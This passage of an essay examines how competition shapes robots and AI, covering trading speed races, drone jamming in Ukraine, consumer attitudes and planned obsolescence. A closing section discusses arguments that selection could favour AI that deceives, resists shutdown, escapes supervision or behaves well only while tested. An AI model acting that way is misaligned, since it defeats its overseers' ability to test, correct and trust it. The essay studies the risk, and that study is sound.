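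Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated to a worldwide prize of about $5 billion a year in shares alone, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. The extrapolation assumes that other stock markets resemble London's, and the range doesn't include the uncertainty in that assumption. They measured the prize but not what firms spent to win it, so the study shows that the race cost other traders money, but not that the racing firms spent all their winnings on cables, microwave links and engineers.

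Not all speed is wasteful. Market makers also use it defensively to update their offers, and VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* largely credits this use for the narrowing of spreads as markets became faster.

### Rules that take away the reward

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rival would benefit only if news broke so late that its order made the current auction and the rival's did not. That window lasts 10 microseconds out of every 100,000, so the lead would matter for one news event in 10,000. Otherwise both orders would enter the same auction and compete on price.

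A deliberate delay, known as a speed bump, can also protect market makers. The exchange briefly holds back orders that would take a standing offer but lets cancellations through at once. A market maker slightly slower than the snipers can then withdraw a stale offer in time. Delaying every message equally would not help, because the messages would still arrive in the same order.

The largest test of batch auctions came in March 2020, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared its 100 largest stocks with similar ones in Korea. Market makers' losses to better-timed orders rose by 36.4 per cent, as the theory predicts. But investors' trading costs rose by only 5.1 per cent, because market makers charged less to cover their other costs and profit. In the less heavily traded stocks, the two effects cancelled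 out.

The pandemic was disrupting markets at the same time. The comparison with Korea reduces this problem, as does leaving February, March and April out of the main analysis, but neither removes it entirely.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the same switch. It reported lower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer, whereas Indriawan and colleagues found higher spreads and, less certainly, slightly fewer shares on offer at the best prices. The two studies may have counted shares differently. The academic study deserves more weight because it had a comparison market and because Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in the result.

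Speed bumps have had promising but less conclusive trials. In 2019 the German exchange Eurex began delaying orders for French share options by 3 milliseconds if they would trigger a trade. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that quoted spreads on Eurex fell by 15.9 per cent and that fewer fast traders seemed to be active there. However, for options listed on both Eurex and its rival Euronext, spreads also fell by 7.2 per cent on Euronext, which had no delay. Some fast traders may have moved to Euronext, which in theory should have widened spreads there. Options traded only on Eurex lost fast traders but showed no other clear change. The delay probably did discourage snipers, but it may not have caused all of the improvement in prices.

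In a laboratory experiment, Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican tested whether trading delays reduce spending on speed (*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, 2019). A research review, *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), reports that participants invested 20 per cent less in speed when market makers could cancel without delay, but that delaying everyone made no difference. Most of the investment remained even when market makers were exempt, because the first sniper through the delay still gets the trade if the market maker is too slow to cancel.

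Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that speed bumps help the exchange that adopts them, but their effect on the whole market remains unclear. Few exchanges have adopted them, possibly because exchanges earn fees on trading volume and fast traders provide much of it. In Taiwan, volume rose after the switch to continuous trading, probably because of sniping. Competition between exchanges can therefore preserve a rule that rewards speed even when the rule costs investors money.

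Cities could face a similar choice of rules for delivery robots. A city that gave each job to the first robot to claim it would start a race to build robots that react faster. If the city instead collected claims for one second and chose the cheapest, a robot that answered a few milliseconds sooner would gain almost nothing.

### Jamming and the drones that got around it

Many of the small drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot, who steers using video from the drone's camera. Both armies learned to jam these links and satellite navigation. A better jammer lowers the value of every radio-controlled drone the other side has already built, even if those drones work as intended.

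One response was to replace the radio with a cable. In 2024, Russia began using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, and Ukraine followed. Radio noise doesn't affect a signal inside the fibre, but the spool adds weight and cost, and the fibre can snag or break. The pilot still controls the whole flight, so the cable makes the drone more robust without making it more autonomous.

Developers also moved part of the pilot's job onto the drone. Often, a person selects the target and software steers the last part of the flight, so losing the link then matters less.

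In an invented example, a radio-controlled drone costs $500 and completes 60 per cent of its missions, so each success costs $833. If jamming cuts its success rate to 15 per cent, each success costs $3,333. A $1,000 drone that completes half its missions despite the jamming costs $2,000 per success, so jamming makes the more expensive drone the cheaper way to complete a mission. The extra $500 could pay for either a cable or onboard guidance, so jamming selects against dependence on radio but not necessarily for autonomy.

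Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rates from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. A Ukrainian government technology official told Reuters in 2024 that such drones could achieve a rate of around 80 per cent. These figures do not come from a controlled trial, and many of the people who could supply them build, buy or promote the systems. Crews may also save the more expensive drones for the missions most likely to succeed.

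Autonomous guidance was still rare in 2024. Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of nearly 2 million drones in total, or 0.5 per cent. She found partial autonomy, with people still making the main decisions, but no fully autonomous warfare.

Later claims suggest wider use. The manufacturer Auterion said in 2025 that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year. Ukraine's military intelligence service said the same year that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Auterion has an interest in announcing large orders, and Ukraine's military may exaggerate what its enemy can do. It is also impossible to tell from parts recovered from a wreck how well the software worked. The autonomous share is probably higher in 2026 than in 2024, but neither army publishes a count of autonomous flights,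 and we can't infer from kit deliveries how often crews use them.

Accounts from the war commonly give a drone's radio or software a useful life of weeks or a few months before the other side adapts. Both sides also put up nets over roads, which can stop a drone no matter how its pilot controls it. In trading, speed remained an advantage for years, whereas the drone war changed which trait mattered, much as the predator and prey robots in Lausanne kept changing tactics. A factory that can switch to a new radio in a week may therefore do better than one that makes the old radio more cheaply.

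The war in Ukraine shows competition over flight speed more clearly than competition over reaction speed. Ukraine builds small interceptor drones to catch the slow, propeller-driven drones that Russia sends against its cities. By 2025 Russia was also using faster, jet-powered versions, which pushes Ukrainian makers to build faster interceptors. A drone that steers itself can react sooner than a piloted one, because it doesn't have to wait for a picture to reach the pilot and a command to come back. But nobody has published measurements of drones' reaction times like those from London, so it is hard to tell how much this advantage contributes to their success.

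### Cheap machines that don't come back

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi et al., 2022) reported that Ukraine lost about 90 per cent of the drones it used in the early phases of the war. A quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, survived about three flights on average, and a fixed-wing drone about six. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the study. One of its authors was a Ukrainian general, so the study had good access to military information but was not fully independent.

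Because these drones have such short lives, a tougher body is a poor investment. Suppose a quadcopter costs $2,000 and lasts three flights, or $667 a flight. Sturdier motors and a stronger frame add $500 and prevent every loss from wear and rough landings, which make up a tenth of all losses. The average life rises to 3.3 flights, but each flight now costs $750, so an army would get more flights for its money from the flimsier version.

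A cheap drone design can also succeed even if most of its missions fail. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, another RUSI study, Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small pilot-steered attack drones failed to reach their targets. Yet they attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. If fitness means the number of units ordered in the next period, frequent losses can raise it, because the army has to replace lost drones as long as it considers the results worth the price.

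These drones also don't need to be self-sufficient. People charge or replace the batteries before launch, and an attack drone on a one-way flight doesn't need to save energy for a return trip. It can use its whole charge, which is also the best policy for the rescue robot in Wawerla and Vaughan's model. Larger reconnaissance drones cost far more and carry expensive cameras, so armies have a stronger reason to make them durable and recover them.

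## What buyers, sellers and regulators ask for

Buyers select robots partly on what they expect them to do. An army can count how many targets its drones hit, but a household has to choose a robot before seeing it work on its own floors. Sellers also influence selection by deciding what to offer and on what terms, and regulators rule out some designs before anyone can buy them.

### What people expect of a product that works alone

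Rijsdijk and Hultink (2003), in *Honey, have you seen our hamster?*, found that people saw advantages in more autonomous household products, but expected them to be more likely to malfunction and harder to understand and use.

Rijsdijk and Hultink (2007), in *How Today's Consumers Perceive Tomorrow's Smart Products*, questioned 184 consumers, 84 of whom judged a vacuum cleaner, a lawn mower or a washing machine. Each of the 84 ranked eight cards describing versions of one product, with high or low levels of autonomy, ability to learn and reactivity, and scored them on seven-point scales. Greater autonomy raised the perceived advantage by 1.40 points on average and the perceived risk by 2.05. The scales don't measure how much weight a buyer gives to advantage and risk, so these figures don't show that people would refuse to buy the product.

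The added risk was 2.60 points for the vacuum cleaner, 2.35 for the mower and 1.19 for the washing machine. A washing machine stays in one place, and people have long trusted it to run a program alone, so familiarity may reduce the fear.

Reactivity meant responding to changes in the surroundings. It made the vacuum cleaner seem more advantageous by 1.45 points but made no clear difference for the mower, whose reactive feature was an anti-theft alarm. People apparently valued particular reactions rather than reactivity in general. The cards didn't vary how fast the product reacted, so the study provides no direct evidence about speed.

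Another common worry is loss of control. For *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall*, Schweitzer and Van den Hende (2016) asked 134 people to list the advantages and disadvantages of a device that monitors its owner's health and recommends food. Of the 197 disadvantages, 73 concerned dependence on the device or giving up responsibility to it. Respondents to a survey in *Smart Product Breakthroughs Depend on Customer Control* (MIT Sloan Management Review) also feared losing control over their lives and data.

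In an experiment with music apps, Schweitzer and Van den Hende found that more autonomous versions made people feel less in control, which made them less willing to adopt the app. In a smart-home experiment, a design that let users intervene increased willingness to adopt among people who are usually slow to take up new technology, but had no effect on enthusiasts. A robot maker that has already sold to enthusiasts may therefore need to add a pause button to reach everyone else. The robot can still make nearly all its own decisions if its owner rarely presses the button.

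### People who like doing the chores

Some people don't want a robot to take over their housework because they find the work meaningful. *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products* (de Bellis, Johar and Poletti, 2023) surveyed 1,004 people representative of the Swiss population. Respondents rated how meaningful they found manual tasks and how much they would like to win each of eight products, four autonomous and four conventional. Three respondents would receive a product they preferred.

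Each extra point on the seven-point scale for the meaning of manual work was associated with a 0.09-point lower preference for autonomous products, measured from −6 to 6. The difference between the two ends of the meaning scale was therefore 0.54 points. The meaning of manual work explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in preferences.

The researchers also compared the Swiss sample with over 8,000 customers who owned a cooking machine. The owners scored 4.29 for meaning, while the Swiss sample scored 4.69. This fits the idea that people who enjoy manual work avoid such machines, but owning one might also have changed how the owners felt about cooking.

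An experiment with 728 North Americans tested cause and effect more directly. Participants first described a manual task that had been meaningful to them, or one that had not. They then rated a vacuum cleaner or lawn mower on a seven-point scale, with these average results:

| Description of the product | After recalling a meaningful task | After recalling a meaningless task |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 5.01 | 5.56 |
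| Partially autonomous | 4.82 | 5.22 |
| Not autonomous | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| Not autonomous, but "highly innovative" | 4.26 | 3.55 |

Only the differences in the top and bottom rows are too large to attribute to chance. Thinking about meaningful manual work lowered the rating of the fully autonomous product, as de Bellis and colleagues expected. But even people who had just recalled a meaningful task rated that product more than a point above the ordinary one.

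In a further experiment, 698 people chose between an autonomous vacuum cleaner and an ordinary one, and 53.3 per cent chose the autonomous one. Participants had divided 100 points between manual and mental tasks according to how much meaning each gave them. With a standard product description, people were about 4.7 percentage points less likely to choose the autonomous cleaner for each extra 10 points they gave manual tasks. The effect disappeared when the description added that the cleaner left time for more meaningful pursuits. A firm can change an advertisement far more cheaply than a robot, so this kind of reluctance probably puts little pressure on design.

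None of these experiments separates autonomy from self-sufficiency, because de Bellis and colleagues use a definition in which an autonomous product is also self-sufficient.

### A price for a car that drives itself

Ratings don't measure how much people would pay. Researchers can estimate this with a choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in price and features. Suppose adding $1,000 to a car's price lowers its attractiveness by 0.2 units, and full automation raises it by 0.98 units. Full automation is then worth 0.98 / 0.2 × $1,000 = $4,900 to buyers.

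Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2017), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?*, ran such an experiment with 1,260 members of a nationwide online panel. They estimated that the average household would pay about $3,500 for partial automation and about $4,900 for full automation, only $1,400 more.

Demand varied widely around the average, splitting about evenly between high, modest and none. In an invented example, a third of buyers would pay $12,000 for full automation, a third $2,700 and a third nothing, for an average of $4,900. If the equipment adds $6,000 to the price, only the first group buys it, and the other two thirds keep driving themselves. Competition would then preserve both designs, and which one grows would depend mainly on how fast the equipment gets cheaper.

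### Why answers and purchases differ

People who answer a questionnaire don't have to pay for the product they say they want. Even in the Swiss lottery, which offered real prizes, an entrant had only about a 1 in 300 chance of winning, so a careless answer was very unlikely to affect what they received.

Survey descriptions can also make products sound better than they are. A card can describe a mower that does the whole lawn without help, while a real mower may get stuck under a hedge. If half of the people who like the description would give up the mower after a month of freeing it, the survey overstates demand for autonomy and understates demand for robustness.

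Surveys can also underestimate demand. Most people who judged autonomous vacuum cleaners in the 2000s had probably never lived with one, and many of their worries were about things that owners learn from experience. A large market for robot vacuums has since developed despite these worries. Surveys are therefore more useful for identifying what might put buyers off than for predicting which design will succeed.

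### Why a seller may prefer a robot that wears out

A firm with no competitors can have a reason to shorten the life of its robots, even though buyers should pay more for robots they expect to last. The economist Ronald Coase showed in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) that a firm that sells something durable competes with its own past and future sales.

Suppose that only one company makes a robot that washes pots in restaurants. A year's use is worth $10,000 to each of 100 large restaurants and $4,000 to each of 100 small ones. Each robot costs $500 to make, and demand lasts two years. The company has three options:

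1. **Rent out robots that last two years.** It charges the large restaurants $10,000 a year each. The small ones go without, because a rent low enough for them would lose more from the large restaurants than it gained.
2. **Sell robots that last two years.** The company would like to charge the large restaurants $20,000. But once they have their robots, it can earn more in the second year by cutting the price to $4,000 for the small restaurants. A large restaurant that foresees this can wait and get its second year for $4,000, so it will pay at most $14,000 at the start.
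3. **Sell robots that last one year.** The large restaurants have to buy again in the second year. The company therefore keeps the price at $10,000, and they have no reason to wait.

| Option | Revenue | Robots made | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent out two-year robots | $2,000,000 | 100 | $1,950,000 |
| Sell two-year robots | $1,800,000 | 200 | $1,700,000 |
| Sell one-year robots | $2,000,000 | 200 | $1,900,000 |

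The one-year robot costs as much to make as the two-year one and does half the work, yet selling it brings in $200,000 more. Coase reasoned that if a product is perfectly durable and buyers are patient, their expectation of price cuts could leave a monopolist charging no more than a competitive industry would. The monopolist can avoid this by renting the product out, promising to limit production or making the product less durable.

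In *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986), Jeremy Bulow showed that a monopolist that sells its products wants them to have uneconomically short lives. Firms with a few competitors have the same incentive, but they also have to consider how durability affects their rivals. A robot that lasts can help its maker by leaving fewer customers for a competitor next year. Bulow therefore found that competition among a few firms could make products either more or less durable, and that these firms could generally gain by colluding to make products that wear out sooner.

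The argument applies best to a maker with a strong patent or customers who can't easily switch. In the restaurant example, a second company could offer the large restaurants a two-year robot for $13,000 and win all of them as customers. Many companies make household robot vacuums, so the cost of making a robot sturdier is a more convincing explanation for a short life than planned replacement.

### Robots that depend on their maker

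A company can also earn money from existing customers without making its robots wear out, as iRobot does by selling dust bags and filters. Suppose two robot vacuums each cost $280 to make. One sells for $300 and needs $60 a year of bags and cloud services, on which the maker earns $40, so over four years the maker earns $20 + $160 = $180. The other needs nothing after the sale, so its maker has to charge $460 to earn the same amount. The dependent robot costs its owner $540 over four years, $80 more than the independent one, but its shop price is $160 lower. If buyers compare only shop prices, market selection will work against self-sufficiency even though it would save them money.

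Restricting repairs has a similar effect. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued the tractor maker Deere, claiming that it kept fully functional repair software from farmers and independent mechanics. When only authorised dealers can complete a repair, the maker and its dealers earn more from breakdowns, so the maker has less reason to prevent them unless breakdowns drive customers to another brand.

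Robots that depend on cloud services can lose functions after their maker closes. When Vorwerk closed Neato in 2023, it promised to keep the robots' cloud services running for at least five years, but in October 2025, about two years later, it announced that it would shut them down. Owners could still start a robot by pressing its button, but they lost the app that controlled schedules and maps, so robots that were as sturdy as before needed more help from a person.

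Owners of Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800, faced a greater loss. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing and that the robots would soon stop working, because they relied on remote servers to hold a conversation. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run their own servers for the robots.

Buyers can't easily avoid such products, because they rarely know how long the support will last. FTC staff examined 184 smart products in 2024 and found that the makers' websites gave no support period for nearly 89 per cent of them. A maker gains little by promising ten years of support if buyers can't compare that promise with its rivals' plans.

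### When the maker rents by the hour

Renting changes who pays for a breakdown. Suppose a sturdier gearbox adds $600 to the cost of a robot and saves $300 a year in repairs for five years. A company that sells the robot with a one-year warranty saves only $300, so it loses money on the gearbox unless buyers pay at least $300 more for the robot. Buyers who can't see inside the robot may not pay the extra. A company that rents the robot out and repairs it saves the full $1,500, whether or not customers know about the gearbox.

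The American company Formic rents out robot arms in this way, and installs and maintains them itself. In 2022 Polar, a Chicago maker of metal parts, was paying Formic the equivalent of $8 an hour for an arm, when the minimum wage was $15. If the customer pays only for the hours an arm works, the owner loses rent whenever it breaks down, and also has to pay for the repair.

Rental can also favour autonomy and self-sufficiency, but only if the rental company, rather than the customer, pays the staff who supervise the robots, free them when they get stuck and charge them. Customers may also treat a rented robot more roughly than one they own, which raises the rental company's costs and makes robustness more valuable to it.

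However, the rental company keeps control of the robot and may make it unusable without a contract. Governments have sometimes objected to this kind of control. In 1953 a US court ordered the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, which would only lease its most important machines, to offer them for sale as well. By Coase's reasoning, such an order can weaken a monopoly, but it can also give the company a reason to make machines that wear out sooner.

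### Rules that limit which designs can be sold

Buyers can choose only among the robots that makers may legally sell. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes most household appliances, so it matters more for warehouse and farm robots than for robot vacuum cleaners.

The regulation generally requires machines to have an emergency stop if one would reduce the risk. Autonomous mobile machines must also, where relevant, let a human supervisor receive information from a distance, stop and restart the machine, or send it to a safe position. Such a machine must not run while this supervisory function is off, but it can still choose its own route and tasks.

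Other requirements favour robustness. Control systems have to withstand ordinary operating stresses and foreseeable attempts at sabotage. Makers also have to prevent collisions when a machine drives itself to a charger, which makes self-sufficiency more expensive but still allows it. If a safety component relies on machine learning and keeps changing its behaviour, an outside body has to assess it before sale. This gives makers a reason to use fixed rules for safety, even where a system that learns might work better.

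The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product; before, it was less clear whether a victim could claim for defective software. It can also make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a missing safety update that was within its control. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 robots, and without an update one in 10,000 will injure somebody, at an average cost of €50,000. The expected cost is €500,000, so an update that prevents these injuries is worth up to €5 a robot.

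Technical standards affect designs in more detail. The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The standard is voluntary, but following it helps makers and installers show that a robot is safe. The revision adds cybersecurity requirements and creates a class of small, weak and slow robots that are cheaper to certify because the requirements for their safety controls are less demanding. An arm qualifies if it weighs at most 10 kilograms, presses with at most 50 newtons and moves at most 25 centimetres a second.

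The rules reward fast reactions, however. The revised standard takes in earlier guidance on cobots. Leaving out allowances for a person's reach and for measurement errors, the distance that a cobot needs in order to stop in time is:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

The usual assumption is that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre a second and needs 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop. If its reaction time is half a second, it has to begin reacting when the person is 1.93 metres away. Cutting the reaction time to a tenth of a second reduces that distance to 0.89 metres. The robot with faster reactions can keep working while people pass about a metre closer, so a crowded factory has a reason to pay for better reactions but not necessarily for faster movement.

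### Where their interests conflict

| Group | Robustness | Speed of reaction | Self-sufficiency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household buyers | Fear malfunctions, but can't easily judge how long a robot will last | Value particular useful reactions | Like products that need no help, though studies don't separate this from autonomy | Mostly favour it; some want to be able to intervene |
| Firms that sell robots | Favour it if it cuts warranty claims or raises the price | Favour it if buyers pay | May profit from supplies and subscriptions | May profit from tying decisions to their own servers |
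| Firms that rent out robots | Favour it, since they pay for breakdowns | Favour it if it increases paid work | Favour it if they pay for charging and servicing | Favour it if they pay for supervision |
| EU and ISO rules | Favour it where failures could hurt people | Favour it near people | Allow it, with protection against collisions | Allow it, with human supervision |

Regulators and hesitant buyers agree about stop controls, so a maker loses little by fitting them. Buyers and sellers disagree most about self-sufficiency.

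Liability could increase robots' dependence on their makers. A company that may have to pay for missing updates has a reason to stay connected to every robot it has sold, and that connection also lets it charge a subscription or switch off features. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will generally require makers of connected products to fix security flaws for at least five years. This should keep more robots safe to use, but it does not require companies to keep maps and schedules online. A robot could therefore receive every security update and still lose the functions that owners of Neato robots lost.

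## The objection from designer control, and the replies

Every robot on sale exists because a firm decided to build it, and engineers chose most of its traits before any customer saw it. If people decide which designs to make and which to drop, competition may produce only what people want. Researchers have debated this since 2023, mostly for software, but the question also applies to robots, which firms copy, modify and discontinue in much the same way.

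### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

He based the claim about AI development on Lewontin's conditions. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, and firms copy some of them more than others. For heredity, which he called retention, each version only has to resemble the one before. A developer can adjust last year's system, imitate a rival's, or reuse the same data and training methods for a system built from scratch. He compared this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft based the replacement on the same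 technology as Chrome, a rival browser.

Hendrycks expected competition to make people hand over decisions gradually. Suppose a company uses an AI to write advertisements. At first an employee checks each one. After months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it asks only for a new campaign based on past successes, and gives the system a bank account and the power to hire people. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do.

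Competition would also weaken the limits on what the systems may do. If one firm tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable. Hendrycks expected deception and resistance to being switched off to spread for similar reasons. He expected this to happen quickly because AI systems could go through millions of generations in a human lifetime. He accepted that one careful developer supplying everyone, or unprecedented global coordination, could prevent this.

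He defines "selfish" broadly, as any behaviour that helps a system spread its own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. By this standard, a cleaning robot that replaces a cleaner is selfish even though it does exactly what its buyer wanted. The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming.

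### Selection with a breeder

Boudry and Friederich object that firms select AI systems much as breeders select dogs. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many dog breeders favoured meekness and obedience, and people often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. The dogs met Lewontin's conditions because they varied in temperament, inherited it and left different numbers of offspring, yet they became the opposite of selfish.

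Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come from wild animals, such as lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse him of switching definitions, since Lewontin's conditions cover both breeding and evolution in the wild, but the expectation of selfishness comes from the wild. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between the two as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether evolution occurs, but argue that it greatly affects which traits evolve.

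Every robot on the market is domesticated in this sense, more completely than house cats, most of which choose their own mates. Domesticated robots can still be dangerous, since an army can control its drones' reproduction and select them for lethality. The objection is only that domesticated machines should turn out roughly as their breeders wish.

### How Darwinian is a robot market?

Boudry and Friederich support the objection with Godfrey-Smith's measures of how Darwinian a process is, which he treats as the axes of an imaginary "Darwinian space". They add an axis of their own for how far intelligent agents guide the process. A robot market would fit roughly as follows:

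| Measure | Standard biological case | Robots on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional errors | Nearly perfect within a model, with deliberate changes between models |
| Borrowing between lineages | Little, since offspring inherit from one or two parents | Frequent, since firms copy rivals and share suppliers |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes mostly have small effects | Smooth for battery size, rough for much of the software |
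| Source of success | The individual's own characteristics | Partly the design, partly price, brand and luck |
| Guidance | None | Deliberate choices by engineers and buyers |

**Copying fidelity** has to be high but not perfect. Without errors there would be nothing new to select, but with too many, improvements disappear as fast as they spread. DNA copying produces about one error in 100,000 letters before repair, and in animals and plants at most about one in 10 billion remains per generation. Sales of the cleaning robot that runs for 20 hours without help grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, while sales of its 10-hour rival grow by a factor of 1.1. If redesigns removed the feature behind the longer run from more than about 15 per cent of the 20-hour robot's successors, the design could not spread while it was still rare, because 1.3 × 0.85 is about 1.1.

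**Borrowing** between lineages weakens natural selection but does not rule it out, since bacteria often exchange genes too.

**A fitness landscape** is a map on which similar designs lie close together and more successful ones lie higher. A slightly bigger battery makes a robot run slightly longer, so the map slopes gently there and a lineage can climb it in small steps. The map has many cliffs where designs differ in their control software, because a single wrong character can stop the robot. Engineers who understand the software can go straight to a distant design that works, but most random changes make the robot fail.

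People can guide how variants are produced, how they are selected, or both. In the Price equation, engineers' deliberate changes appear in the redesign term. Boudry and Friederich consider guided selection more important than guided variation, because a breeder working with random variants still determines which ones are kept. But in a market, many buyers each choose a robot for one household or factory, and nobody chooses the overall mix.

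### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich cite two industries in which dangerous products became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who fear crashes, so they have reason to investigate accidents and publish good safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Better engineering and regulation also made flying safer.

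Early critics of nuclear energy predicted that suppliers would rush to build cheap reactors and let safety decline. Nuclear energy instead became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, and safety standards have become stricter. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think the rules have become excessive.

The two cases show that competition need not erode safety, which Hendrycks accepts, but they are weaker evidence that competition itself improves it. Households can't tell which reactor supplied their electricity, so customers could hardly have selected for safe reactors, and regulators must have done most of the selecting. Even in aviation, competition can reduce safety. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and regulators grounded it after two crashes within five months in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

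Engineers also know in detail how a reactor can fail, for instance by losing coolant, so they can write rules for each failure. Boudry and Friederich concede that this works less well for general-purpose AI because it has so many uses. The same problem arises for robots with many uses. A welding arm behind a fence can hurt people in a few predictable ways, but a humanoid that cooks, carries laundry and helps an elderly person out of bed can fail in more ways than its maker can list.

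### What breeders get without asking

Darwin's account of unconscious selection in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) weakens the objection. People who breed from their best animals can change a breed without meaning to. Darwin cited two flocks of Leicester sheep that descended from the same stock with no outside blood, yet looked like different varieties after more than fifty years of separate ownership. Boudry and Friederich also mention crops that turned poisonous, as potatoes often did, when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

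Something similar could happen to robots. Suppose two robots each meet 20 doubtful situations a month, 4 of which are real hazards. Robot A asks its owner what to do in all 20, while robot B asks in only 5, including 2 of the hazards. Owners find A annoying and give B better ratings, so the maker bases its next model on B. After several rounds, the company has a robot that rarely bothers anyone but drives on through half of the hazards it meets, a result nobody wanted even though the engineers approved every version.

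A maker can correct such a trait once it notices the harm, which is easier to notice when accidents are frequent and have an obvious cause than when a scorched cable starts a fire months later. Robot B carries on because owners dislike interruptions, not to preserve itself. Designer control can therefore produce unwanted and dangerous traits through unconscious selection, but this gives no particular reason to expect selfish ones.

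### When every firm has a reason to cut corners

Firms may also see a problem and still be unable to afford to fix it alone. Suppose two robot makers share a market that yields 100 million dollars of profit a year before the cost of human supervision, which is 10 million for each firm. If only one firm drops supervision, its lower prices win it 70 of the 100 million. But accidents with an unsupervised fleet frighten customers away from robots in general, which costs each firm 16 million. Each firm's profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

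| | Rival keeps supervision | Rival drops supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps supervision | 40 | 4 |
| Firm drops supervision | 54 | 18 |

Each firm earns more by dropping supervision, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn 18 million each, although they would have earned 40 million each if both had kept it. Both boards can foresee this outcome from the table, but that doesn't change either firm's incentive. Hendrycks has this situation in mind when he argues that competition will make firms give up control.

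Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce results nobody intended, but point out that consumers, regulators and courts can change the rewards. Suppose the law made each firm pay the full 32 million for accidents with its own fleet. A firm that dropped supervision alone would earn 38 million instead of 40 million. If its rival had dropped supervision, the firm would earn 20 million by keeping it and 18 million by dropping it. Both firms would therefore keep it. Designer control in a competitive market thus depends on someone outside the competing firms who can set rules that reach every serious competitor.

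### Judging a machine by its behaviour

Engineers increasingly use control software whose inner workings they can't fully explain, so even after testing a robot they can't reliably predict what it would do in a situation they haven't tried. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders were always in this position. People bred dogs and crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and plant breeders still expose seeds to radiation and keep the useful mutants. Although these breeders were poorly informed, theirs wasn't the kind of blind selection that favours selfishness.

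But behavioural tests are particularly bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a robot does something dangerous on average once in a million hours. A test of 10,000 hours has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the maker needs about 3 million hours of testing, or 342 robots running day and night for a year. If it sells 100,000 robots that each work 1,000 hours a year, it should expect about 100 such failures annually.

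A designer's misjudgment can do more harm in robots than in animals because robots are copied more faithfully. A breeder who misjudges a dog gets one bad dog and may get some bad puppies, while a maker who misjudges a control program installs the same fault in every unit. Unlike the breeder, the maker can correct every unit with one update, but only after finding the fault.

A system that understood its situation might also behave well only while people were testing it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system that hides selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to do better than honest ones over many generations without their designers effectively selecting against them. This is a fair criticism of the claim that natural selection would be the cause. But an inspector would find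 the deception just as hard to detect whatever its cause, and Boudry and Friederich admit that their argument does not rule out other routes to catastrophic deception.

### The 2026 exchange

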